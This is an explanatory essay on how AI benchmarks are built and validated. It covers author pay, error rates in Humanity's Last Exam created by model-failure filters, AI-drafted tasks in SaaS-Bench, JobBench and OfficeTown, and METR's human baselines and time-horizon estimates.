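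Organisers who pay only for accepted tasks shift most of this cost to the authors. With a 15.1% chance of acceptance, the author in the example would need about $5,900 per accepted task to earn the same $900 per candidate. At $2,000 per accepted task, the author would earn about $300 on average for ten hours of work, or $30 an hour. Good authors earn more than the average and weaker ones may give up, so the arrangement can raise the quality of submissions. However, it also discourages authors from risking unpaid work on bold tasks, and organisers save money by rejecting borderline submissions.

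### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected questions for Humanity's Last Exam largely on these terms. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, they and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees.

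Authors first had to submit each question to several leading models. An exact-answer question could proceed only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter and went to human reviewers. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and eventually to 2,500 public questions, and kept a further set private.

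The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got one to three reviews in the first round. Good questions then went to a second round, where organisers or trained reviewers had to approve them. But according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account by the organisers, reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to reject a vague question, but few people can check a graduate-level derivation that quickly.

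After publishing the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers paid the public to find errors. According to Scale AI's page on the exam, they removed the errors correctly reported by 21 March 2025, along with questions that were easy to look up. To find those questions, they selected the ones a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then checked each by hand.

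A few months later, FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, done with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share more precisely, at 29%. Contradicting the literature is a bad sign for an answer that is supposed to be unambiguous, although it doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, since the organisers had allowed questions based on unpublished research.

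In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied with an estimate that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count against an answer. The counting rule therefore accounts for a good part of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The stricter rule will count some correct answers as errors, because a dissenting reviewer can be wrong, while the more lenient rule will miss errors that only one reviewer had the knowledge to notice.

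Even by the organisers' estimate, 15.4% of the answers are disputed. If all of those are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85%, and a model that scores much higher has probably learned some of the incorrect official answers.

### How a filter collects wrong answers

Careless review explains only part of this, because the filter raises the error rate before any reviewer sees a question. The models fail a question if it is too hard for them, but they also appear to fail if they answer correctly and the author's answer is wrong.

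Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong official answer. The models give the official answer to 80% of the sound questions and 2% of the faulty ones.

| | Correct official answer | Wrong official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted | 950 | 50 |
| Removed because the models gave the official answer | 760 | 1 |
| Questions kept | 190 | 49 |

The filter keeps 239 questions, and 49 of them, or 20.5%, have a wrong answer. No author has become more careless, yet the error rate has quadrupled. In general, if e is the initial share of wrong answers, m the chance that the models match a correct official answer, and w the chance that they match a wrong one, the share of wrong answers after filtering is

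e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − m)].

The problem gets worse as models improve. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those would remain alongside the 49 faulty ones, so about half the benchmark would be faulty. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam let through roughly 19% of attempts, close to the 24% of questions in the example. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because question writers could try several versions of the same question.

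Removing searchable questions probably had a similar effect. An official answer that a model can find online is more likely to be right. A question whose official answer contradicts the literature will rarely look searchable, because a search leads to a different answer. The procedure was a reasonable way to stop models from looking up answers, but it would tend to keep the questions that FutureHouse later objected to.

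Prizes add to the pressure. An author trying to defeat a model learns only that its answer differs from theirs, and can't tell from this whether they have found a real weakness, phrased the question ambiguously or made a mistake.

When a program grades the tasks, keeping only those that models fail also selects for overly strict tests. Loose tests, like several in Terminal-Bench 2.0, tend to drop out. The criteria that Patwardhan and colleagues list for GDPval's automatic screening concern the task itself, such as its relevance and complexity. A project that doesn't require models to fail avoids selecting for such errors, but it may end up with more tasks that models can already do.

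Organisers who want only hard questions can reduce the damage by checking answers thoroughly after the filter, when fewer questions are left. An hour of independent solving for each of the 2,500 public questions, at $90 an hour, would have cost $225,000, less than half the prize pool, though some of the mathematics would take much longer. It would help to start with questions on which several models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, since models that simply can't solve a question tend to give different wrong answers. A person still has to decide these cases, because a good question might expose a misconception that all the models share.

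### Corrected versions

Several corrected versions now exist. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted, and the organisers announced HLE-Rolling, which they would continue to update. The most extensive revision comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops its own models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review all 2,500 questions and ran several models eight times on each. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

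The 46% revision rate (1,143 revisions) overstates the share of official answers that were wrong, because some revisions changed only the author's explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The scores allow a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on all text-only questions and 38.04 points on those with a changed question or answer. If the whole gain came from that group, the group makes up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The gains of Google's Gemini 3 Pro give the same share. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong answers should be lower.

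The same scores suggest that many of these questions had seemed hard because they were faulty. Before the revision, GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the group, below its 33% on the full text-only set. Afterwards it scored 52% on the group, above its 43% on the full set.

Part of that rise may come from the method, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers to find suspicious questions and sometimes to propose repairs. A corrected answer is therefore more likely to be one that models give. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently and a third group of experts made the final decision, which should limit the bias but can't remove it. The seven models with published scores ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, except for two that had been tied.

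One of the revisions is open to dispute. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model accepts the first one's words if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently and gets slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, which is what the theory predicts. But the question's original writer may have intended the hardware effect to be the difficult part. If so, the answer was fine and the question needed another sentence.

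They were more cautious outside mathematics, computing and the natural sciences, where they mostly left doubtful questions unchanged. The published files still include the 689 uncertain questions, each with a note on what is in doubt and what kind of specialist could resolve it.

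## Tasks written by AI or with its help

HLE-Verified used models to help repair finished exam questions. Other benchmark builders use models much earlier to draft instructions, invent files or write tests. A task is synthetic if an AI model generated all or most of its content. Many recent tasks fall between synthetic and handwritten, so it matters which parts the model wrote.

### From handwritten to generated

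The bookkeeper who wrote the invoicing task could have done all the work herself, or used a chatbot only to tidy the wording. She could also have described the problem in three sentences, had a model write the script, spreadsheet, solution and tests, and then corrected them. In the most automated version, a model also generates the problem, and a program keeps the task if the tests fail on the untouched files and pass with the model's solution.

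| Arrangement | Idea | Files | Instructions | Solution | Tests or rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes everything | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| A model polishes the text | Person | Person | Person, reworded by a model | Person | Person |
| A model drafts and an expert edits | Person or model | Mostly model, sometimes with real files | Model, edited by the expert | Model, checked by the expert | Model, edited by the expert |
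| A model generates and a program filters | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Real projects don't always follow this order. OSWorld 2.0 kept a model as a source of ideas and left most of the other work to people. JobBench, described below, takes its ideas from people and uses AI to build much of the rest. The resulting tasks will have different weaknesses. A model's idea may be unrealistic even if people build it carefully, while the files AI builds for an expert's idea may be too tidy. A model can also influence a task without writing any of it, as in APEX-Agents, where experts used model output to make their drafts harder. To be useful, a record of how a task was made therefore has to cover each part separately.

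### Instructions that read like prompts

The call for contributions to the first edition of Terminal-Bench required people to write the task description and the solution themselves. Coding assistants could generate the other files if a person verified them. The organisers feared that heavy use of assistants would produce tasks that were artificially easy for the models behind those assistants. This is plausible, because a model asked for a problem will tend to suggest one whose solution appears often in its training data.

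The rule is surprisingly relaxed about tests, which it treats like the other files. Auditors have found many faults in tests, and a person verifying a generated test can easily overlook what it fails to check. But the rule does protect the two parts that determine what the task is about and whether somebody has really solved it.

Bercovich calls AI-written instructions the most common and most obvious problem in task writing, though he gives no count. He recognises them by their tone, length and excessive structure. They read like prompts, which are meant to help an agent succeed, whereas a benchmark is supposed to test whether it can. He advises authors to write instructions by hand or to edit a model's suggestions heavily.

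Even asking a chatbot to polish the instructions can change a task. Suppose the bookkeeper's instructions say only that the script stops halfway through March. A chatbot that has seen the solution might add that the script should handle special characters in client names. The addition is correct and makes the instructions clearer, but it also reveals why the script fails, and finding that out was half the work.

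Longer instructions are also risky because, as Bercovich sees it, every additional word is a chance to introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. If a chatbot adds that the script should "log all errors appropriately", an agent may spend time on a log that nobody grades, and a reviewer has to decide whether to delete the sentence or write a test for it.

### Two meanings of "novel"

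People who call a task novel may mean that it is unseen, with no copy in a model's training data, or that it is unfamiliar, with nothing closely resembling it in that data. An unseen task can still be very similar to something in the training data.

A task is unseen if it differs from every training text, and unfamiliar if it differs from each of them by more than some threshold. The difficulty is choosing how to measure the difference. Two bookkeeping problems can require the same five steps without sharing a sentence, so a search for matching text will not detect the resemblance.

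Tasks generated by a model are usually new in their details, but they tend to resemble its training data, because a model learns to produce text that is likely given that data. If asked for a bookkeeping problem, a model might invent a bakery with 212 invoices, one of them entered twice. Nobody has published this bakery's accounts, so no model can have memorised them. But duplicate invoices are a standard textbook problem, which is probably why the model suggested one.

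Experts also write familiar tasks, especially when they are tired or short of ideas. Their advantage is that they can draw on events that never reached the web. Familiar tasks are sometimes appropriate, since most bookkeeping is routine and a test meant to represent an ordinary week should contain routine problems. Familiarity becomes a fault when evaluators present success on such problems as evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar situations.

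Because contamination covers close variants as well as copies, a task can be contaminated on the day a model writes it.

### Chatbots that nobody declares

Organisers can only record which parts a model wrote if they know that somebody used one. This problem is older than most of the benchmarks discussed here. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising job. The job was short and low-paid, and chatbots were much weaker then, so the estimate doesn't show how many specialists use them to write evaluation tasks today.

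The incentive to use AI depends on how authors are paid. An author paid a fixed fee per task doubles her hourly earnings if she finishes in half the time, while one paid by the hour gains nothing from working faster unless she also bills for the hours she saved. Either may use a chatbot simply because she uses one for all her other writing.

Reviewers who look for a chatbot's tone will catch only careless authors, because good editing removes the tone and an author who takes only the idea from a chatbot leaves no trace in the text. A reviewer could ask where a problem came from and request the old emails or earlier versions of the files, but an author often can't share a client's correspondence.

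Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built AI tools into the platform where experts write tasks for *JobBench*, and the platform logs how the experts use them. This is more practical than a ban, because experts have less reason to go elsewhere for help and reviewers can see what they did. However, the platform can't record an expert's use of a chatbot on their phone.

Some evaluators may not mind how an author works as long as the finished task is good. That is reasonable if the task only has to be clear, solvable and correctly graded, since reviewers can check all of this without knowing who wrote it. It is less reasonable if the buyer is paying for an expert's own knowledge, because the buyer may pay $90 an hour for something a model could have produced for a few cents, then cite the results as evidence about knowledge that models lack. An author who pastes a confidential task into a chatbot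 may also expose it to the chatbot's developer.

### Drafts that experts challenge

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SaaS-Bench* that a model did most of the drafting. Their benchmark tests whether agents can use business software in a web browser, such as programs for accounting, personnel records or customer relations. It has 106 tasks in 23 real open-source applications, and 99 of the tasks involve at least two.

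Each task starts as a short outline based on the daily work of a professional role, such as a finance operator. Claude Opus 4.6 turns the outline into a scenario with a goal, a list of applications, reference steps and an expected result. After a review, the model adapts this template to the actual software, with logins, records and documents. Much of the software also needed data, because a newly installed accounting program, for example, has no customer records. Where Shi and colleagues found no suitable public data, they used language models to generate it.

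At both stages, a human expert called a Challenger looks for ambiguities, impossible steps and contrived work. A senior expert, the Refiner, then accepts the task, rejects it or says what has to change. Many tasks needed two or three rounds. Experts later scored each task on paper and carried it out in the software to see whether the verifier matched the instructions. Only 45% of the candidates passed, which implies roughly 235 candidates for the 106 accepted tasks.

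On the scoring form, reviewers flag a task if its last step records a summary in a customer database only to add another application, if its steps are unrelated, or if most of its difficulty comes from exact wording and cell values. For tasks with images or documents, they also check that the agent needs to open them and that the answer isn't already in the instructions. The objection to exact wording is similar to Bercovich's complaint about over-long instructions, although the two projects test quite different skills.

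Some accepted tasks still look contrived. In one, the agent approves an employee's expense claim, enters the bill and the payment in the accounting program, and then creates an entry in the customer database to record that the reimbursement is complete. That last step closely resembles the first fault on the reviewers' list. In another, the agent handles a software consultancy's invoices and sets up a ticketed event to celebrate a client's milestone. A consultancy could hold such an event, but few accountants would expect to set it up. These are only two tasks, and Shi and colleagues chose them to show how agents fail, so they may not be typical.

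The review favours tasks with a strict order of steps and a definite expected value at every checkpoint. The form gives the lowest mark for verifiability to a request such as writing "a reasonable document". This excludes vague tasks, but also much office work in which people have to decide what is reasonable.

### Tasks that agents can finish between them

People had more control over the task ideas in JobBench. Li and colleagues started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated their duties by how much they would like to hand them over to AI. The benchmark has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, written with experts recruited through Upwork and Prolific, a site for research participants. Reporters particularly wanted help checking facts against reference material, so in one task an agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find the communities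 at high risk and prepare a package for an editor.

An expert sketches the scenario, the difficulties, the expected output and the standards it should meet. AI then helps expand the sketch into files, full instructions and grading criteria. The benchmark has a main set and an easy set, each with 65 tasks. In the main set, 51.7% of the files are real public records and the rest are synthetic. All the files in the easy set are real.

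The candidate tasks then go through three filters. An AI agent checks whether the instructions match the files, whether the work is plausible and whether the criteria are correct. Human annotators then improve the instructions and delete weak criteria. Finally, several agents attempt the task repeatedly, and the organisers keep it only if the attempts together satisfy more than 90% of its rubric. Overall, 71% of the candidates passed.

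The last filter works differently from the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions that models failed. Li and colleagues group their criteria into chains, and an attempt gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. If an agent completes a chain in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts completes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A task can therefore pass the filter even if no attempt comes close to finishing the whole task.

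This explains how the benchmark can be hard even though its tasks are demonstrably possible. For 95.4% of the chains in the accepted tasks, at least one attempt succeeded, but the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored only 45.9% on the main set. JobBench mostly measures how much one agent can do, in a single attempt, of the work that several agents have completed between them.

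The filter removes many faulty criteria, because an agent is unlikely to satisfy a wrong one by accident. It also removes tasks that require expert judgment no current model has, and those may be the most valuable tasks an expert can write. A fair task that no agent could solve in the spring of 2026 would have failed the filter, even if a newer model could solve it now.

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a model judge wrongly accepts an impossible chain 3% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Li and colleagues compared their usual judge with a stronger model and found that the scores differed by less than 0.7%. This suggests that the average scores are reliable, but rare errors can still make a filter that counts any success wrong. People could check a sample of the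 chains that only one attempt completed.

### Simulated offices

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more to the model. Human experts acted out projects to produce realistic files for APEX-Agents, but in OfficeTown models play all the employees of an organisation, and the tasks come from the work they give one another.

The researchers only need to describe what the organisation does, in as little as one sentence. The system then creates departments, staff, customers and a first set of files, some of them from public sources. Juniper Financial Modelling, one of the invented firms, has twelve employees, all played by GPT-5.5. They hold meetings, send emails, pass work to AI assistants and ask for revisions. In one meeting, they plan a cash forecast for a customer. Over 181 simulated days, the number of files at the firm grew from 27 to 497.

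When a simulated employee delegates work, the researchers can turn the request into a task by saving the files that the employee was allowed to see at that moment. They leave out everything that came later, including the solution. Commissioned work is limited because nobody can export what a real employee has learned in six months at a firm, but a simulation stores all of this knowledge. However, the simulated history contains only what a model predicts would happen in an office.

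A language model drafts each rubric, and a separate model-based review checks it for errors and gaps. The project also recruited 71 human experts to judge whether tasks were realistic, clear and feasible. Their records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and include 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks from 23 organisations. In one task, the agent compares two ways of clamping a metal part for machining and must supply a workbook and calculation code that agree with each other.

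The final tasks received less human checking than the number of experts suggests. Twelve of the 406 tasks have only a model-based review on record. Experts commented on the other 394, but the researchers may have changed those tasks afterwards, and Wei and colleagues state that the later edits did not go through another human review. The experts saw an average of about 31 criteria per candidate, while the final tasks have about 12 each.

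Wei and colleagues also used the results of trial runs with several models to choose the tasks and criteria. The effect depends on the rule they applied. If they kept criteria on which models differed, the benchmark would be better at ranking models, but it would leave out requirements that every model met or missed, even those a client would care about. GPT-6 Astra's score of 74.4% then couldn't be read as the share of an office's work that the model could do.

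The same simulation supplied training material, and the results bear on whether tasks from one generator are too similar. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on demonstrations and exercises from OfficeTown. They kept these separate from the test tasks but warn that different tasks may still share a project or a similar meaning. The model's average rubric score rose by about 5 points on OfficeTown's own benchmark and by 11 on JobBench's easy set. If overlap with the test tasks had driven the improvement, the larger gain should have been on OfficeTown's benchmark.

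The largest gain, 21 points, was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has little to do with office work. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly how to use files and tools, rather than the particular habits of OfficeTown's organisations. But it completed fewer than 5% of the OfficeTown tasks even after training, and a larger model might make better use of any resemblance.

### Whether models favour their own tasks

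Terminal-Bench's organisers worried that tasks written by a model would be too easy for that model. SaaS-Bench offers a rough check, because Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the tasks and was also tested on them. It completed only two of the 106 tasks and met 43.2% of the weighted checkpoints, slightly less than the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret. On SaaS-Bench, Opus 4.6 was 6.2 points ahead on checkpoints, although GPT-5.4 completed four tasks. On JobBench, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points behind when each model used its own developer's software, and 3.5 points ahead when both used a program called OpenClaw. Its larger lead on SaaS-Bench might come from a small advantage in having drafted the tasks, or Opus 4.6 might be better at operating a browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, matched Opus 4.6 on JobBench but scored only 23.3% on SaaS-Bench,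 so there is no sign of a general advantage for Claude models.

A proper test needs tasks from at least two models. Let S(m, g) be the score of model m on tasks generated by model g. For models A and B, calculate

F = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, B) − S(B, B)].

If A is simply the better model, it should lead by about the same amount on both sets, and F will be close to zero. If A leads by 8 points on its own tasks but by only 2 on B's, F is 6, which suggests that at least one of the models benefits from its own style. A third set, written by human experts from the same outlines, would show which of the two rankings is closer to the ranking on human-written tasks. SaaS-Bench can't be used to calculate F because a single model drafted all its tasks.

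JobBench can't settle the matter either. Models score higher on its set with only real files than on its set with many synthetic ones, but Li and colleagues also made the tasks with real files easier by including fewer difficulties and not requiring web searches.

If a model writes a set of questions and some of its official answers are wrong, the errors can favour related models even when the questions are equally hard for every model. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong, and two models each answer 90% of the remaining questions correctly. One is closely related to the generator and repeats half of its mistakes, while the other repeats none. The related model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%, and the other scores 81%. Running the generated solution against the generated tests won't reveal such mistakes, but an expert's independent answer might.

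### Models as designers of evaluations

Deciding what is worth testing is a different skill from writing out somebody else's idea, and METR examined it in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assess public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations in one of the tests, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

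Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's researchers still have to come up with their own evaluations. This is consistent with the higher rating if the bar is a minimum standard, since a competent design can still fail to measure anything METR wants to know. It would conflict with the rating if clearing the bar meant that METR could use the result.

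The result fits the experience of OSWorld 2.0's developers. It also supports JobBench's division of labour, in which an expert decides what the task is about and AI builds much of it. SaaS-Bench is a partial exception because the model fills in the scenario, but its reviewers rejected more than half of the candidate tasks.

### The case for generation

The strongest practical reason to use a model is that it drafts tasks cheaply, though extra review offsets some of the saving. In the previous section's example, a candidate task costs $900 to write and $300 to review, so at a 45% acceptance rate each accepted task costs about $2,700. If a model drafts the candidate for $20 but the review costs $600 because the experts have more to correct, the cost per accepted task falls to about $1,400 at the same acceptance rate. Nearly all of that pays for review, so free drafts would save only another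 $44 per accepted task.

In this example, drafting tasks with a model costs more than writing them by hand if fewer than about 23% of the model's candidates pass. Organisers may then be tempted to speed up the review, which lowers the cost immediately but lets more faults into the benchmark.

Generation also makes larger test sets affordable, and these give more precise scores. For a model that passes 60% of 406 tasks, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points if the tasks are independent, compared with 4.5 points for 120 tasks. But OfficeTown's tasks are not fully independent, because an average of nearly 18 come from each organisation and many share files. Even a correlation of 0.05 between results within an organisation would raise the standard error to about 3.3 points. A hundred more tasks from the same 23 organisations would therefore improve precision less than a hundred from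 new ones.

A generator can also replace tasks that have leaked. Wei and colleagues could let Juniper's staff work for another six months, collect the new assignments, and publish them without needing a client's permission. No model would have seen these assignments, but they might well be just as familiar as the old ones.

Another advantage is that a builder can control difficulty by asking for more applications, steps or conditions. On SaaS-Bench, the average score falls from 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27% on tasks with 18 or more. Longer tasks also tend to involve more applications, so the number of checkpoints probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

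Adding steps is a crude way to make a task hard. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each checkpoint, and the checkpoints are independent, it will complete only 3.5% of tasks with 15 checkpoints, even if every step is routine. Bercovich distinguishes between the difficulty of the problem itself and what he calls clerical difficulty, where an agent can fail for putting a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. A model writing tasks can easily add more of the clerical kind. On the expense-claim task, Claude Opus 4.6 met 80% of the weighted checkpoints, and the only genuine error Shi and colleagues found was a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March.

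## Measuring difficulty with human baselines

The number of checkpoints in a task shows how many things an agent has to get right, but not how hard they are. To compare the difficulty of very different tasks, evaluators often ask how long a person would need for each. The task's author can't find out by timing herself, because she already knows the solution. Evaluators therefore pay for human baselines, which are timed attempts by qualified people, called baseliners, who did not write the task.

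METR uses the results to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a baseliner two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

### Why time?

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says that an ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models soon go from failing most of it to passing most of it, and researchers then have to compare scores on different tests. Measuring how long each task takes a person puts all tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples ranging from picking out a program file by its name (3 seconds) to fixing the input files of a molecular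 simulation (9 minutes) and making a stock-trading program run 30 times faster (8 hours).

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that time misses part of what makes a task hard. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as other people multiply two two-digit numbers, although far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure, because models already answer questions that hardly anyone can answer and still fail at ordinary errands. He thinks time is closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, which METR has found difficult to count.

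Other measures of difficulty also have problems. Price should reflect both time and expertise, but OpenAI found that it did not predict models' success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. METR (2026) has no explanation for this in its January note on the limits of its method. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But people disagree about what counts as messy. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all.

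The time a task takes humans predicts models' results fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.83. However, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the relationship uneven. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made tasks barely any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

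METR's recordings of baseliners suggest a partial explanation. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model reads the same instructions in seconds. Much of the difference in human time between two short tasks may therefore have little to do with how hard the work is.

### How METR timed its tasks

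METR's main collection is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, ranging from 1 minute to 30 hours. They added seven eight-hour machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, another METR benchmark, along with 66 new tasks of under a minute, called SWAA.

The HCAST baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years' experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR discarded attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. It paid for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

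To rate a task's length, METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For n successful times t₁ to tₙ, this is

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

If three people need 2, 2 and 16 hours to finish a task, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 6.7. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted models' results better. Ordinary averages would lengthen the ratings by about 25%.

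METR handled the other two collections differently. On RE-Bench, it fixed the time at eight hours and measured how well people did. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the standard may be higher than it would have been without them. For the SWAA tasks, METR's own employees answered in a web app that timed only the question itself. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task.

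The ratings also depend on whom METR hired. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at leading AI developers, would be faster. People who already knew the code would be faster still, as METR found when it compared contractors with maintainers on its own software. In that small comparison, the contractors' times fitted the models' results better than the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore best understood as referring to tasks that take a competent newcomer two hours.

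### What a baseline costs

Suppose an evaluator wants k successful attempts at a task that takes h hours, pays an hourly wage w, and expects a share s of the attempts to succeed. On average it takes k/s attempts to get k successes. If failed attempts take the full time too, the expected cost is

k × h × w / s.

If a baseline requires three successful attempts, and half of all attempts succeed, then at $100 an hour it costs $1,200 to baseline a 2-hour task and $24,000 to baseline a 40-hour task. Baselining a 10-hour task costs $6,000, twice the base price METR's bounty would have paid the task's author.

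These assumptions are close to METR's experience. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%, though their appendix gives about 460 HCAST attempts, which would make the rate 62%. There were about 3.5 successes per task, excluding tasks that nobody completed.

The wage is harder to establish. In its reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR put its baselining costs at over $150,000. If that covered the 2,529 hours of attempts in the paper, METR paid an average of at least $59 an hour, including bonuses.

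The formula overstates the cost when people give up early. If each failed attempt at the 40-hour task ends after ten hours, the expected cost falls from $24,000 to $15,000. The formula understates the cost if the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which happened at METR. If only one in five full-length attempts succeeds, the expected cost rises to $60,000. Rein adds that long tasks often need rarer and more expensive specialists. Even so, he thinks creating the tasks costs more than timing people on them, at least for tasks of the length METR used in 2025.

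### The eight-hour cut-off

METR limited the hours it paid baseliners for, so they could not have completed a 40-hour task. The limit kept costs down but distorted the ratings of the longer tasks, because METR averaged only successful attempts.

The HCAST contributor illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. The first takes a person anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every length equally likely, and the second takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours. Everyone who finishes within eight hours needed between one and eight hours, whichever task they did. The successful attempts therefore look the same for both tasks:

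| | 1–10 hours | 1–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| True average time | 5.5 hours | 50.5 hours |
| Share finishing within 8 hours | 78% | 7% |
| Average time of those who finish | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Attempts needed for three successes | about 4 | about 42 |

The failures show which task is longer, but METR's average leaves them out. METR would probably not have rated the second task at four or five hours, though. If it had paid for four attempts, there is about a 75% chance that all would have failed and METR would have had to estimate the time.

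Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for including unfinished attempts. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. An attempt that stops unfinished after eight hours counts as evidence that the task takes that person longer than eight hours. Suppose two people finish in 3 and 5 hours and two others are still working when time runs out at eight hours. METR's method gives 3.9 hours. If the chance of finishing is the same in every hour, the survival estimate of the average is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, here 24/2, or 12 hours.

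METR had reasons for not doing this. Rein says a failure may only show that METR assigned the task to someone who had never used a particular tool, or that the person got bored. He would also want more attempts per task before relying on the failures. The bonuses made failures even less informative, because a baseliner who doubted they could finish a task could earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to an easier one. If the two unsuccessful people in the example had left after one hour each, the survival estimate would be only 5 hours, even though an hour of unsuccessful work is little evidence of how long the task takes.

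METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for the models. Since it paid them for up to eight hours, it expected a horizon of around eight hours, but got about 1.5. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the pay scheme and don't treat the figure as a measure of human ability. They accept that leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks seem shorter than they are, especially since fewer than half the attempts at many of these tasks succeeded. If so, the models' horizons are underestimated too.

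### Tasks with no successful baseline

METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so it estimated how long they would take a human. It based the estimates on the lengths of similar tasks and of quality-assurance runs, in which someone had worked through the task under looser conditions.

The contributor's task was one of these. METR judged its length mainly by the hours the contributor's own playtester reported, even though a higher figure meant more pay for both the playtester and the contributor. METR's data lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of these numbers has to be wrong, though the contributor does not accuse anybody of lying.

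Comparing estimated and measured times would show how common such errors are. In an online discussion of METR's statistical model, Alexander Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks that had both, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average. This recollection is second-hand, so it deserves little weight. If it is about right, many tasks estimated at ten hours could take three or thirty.

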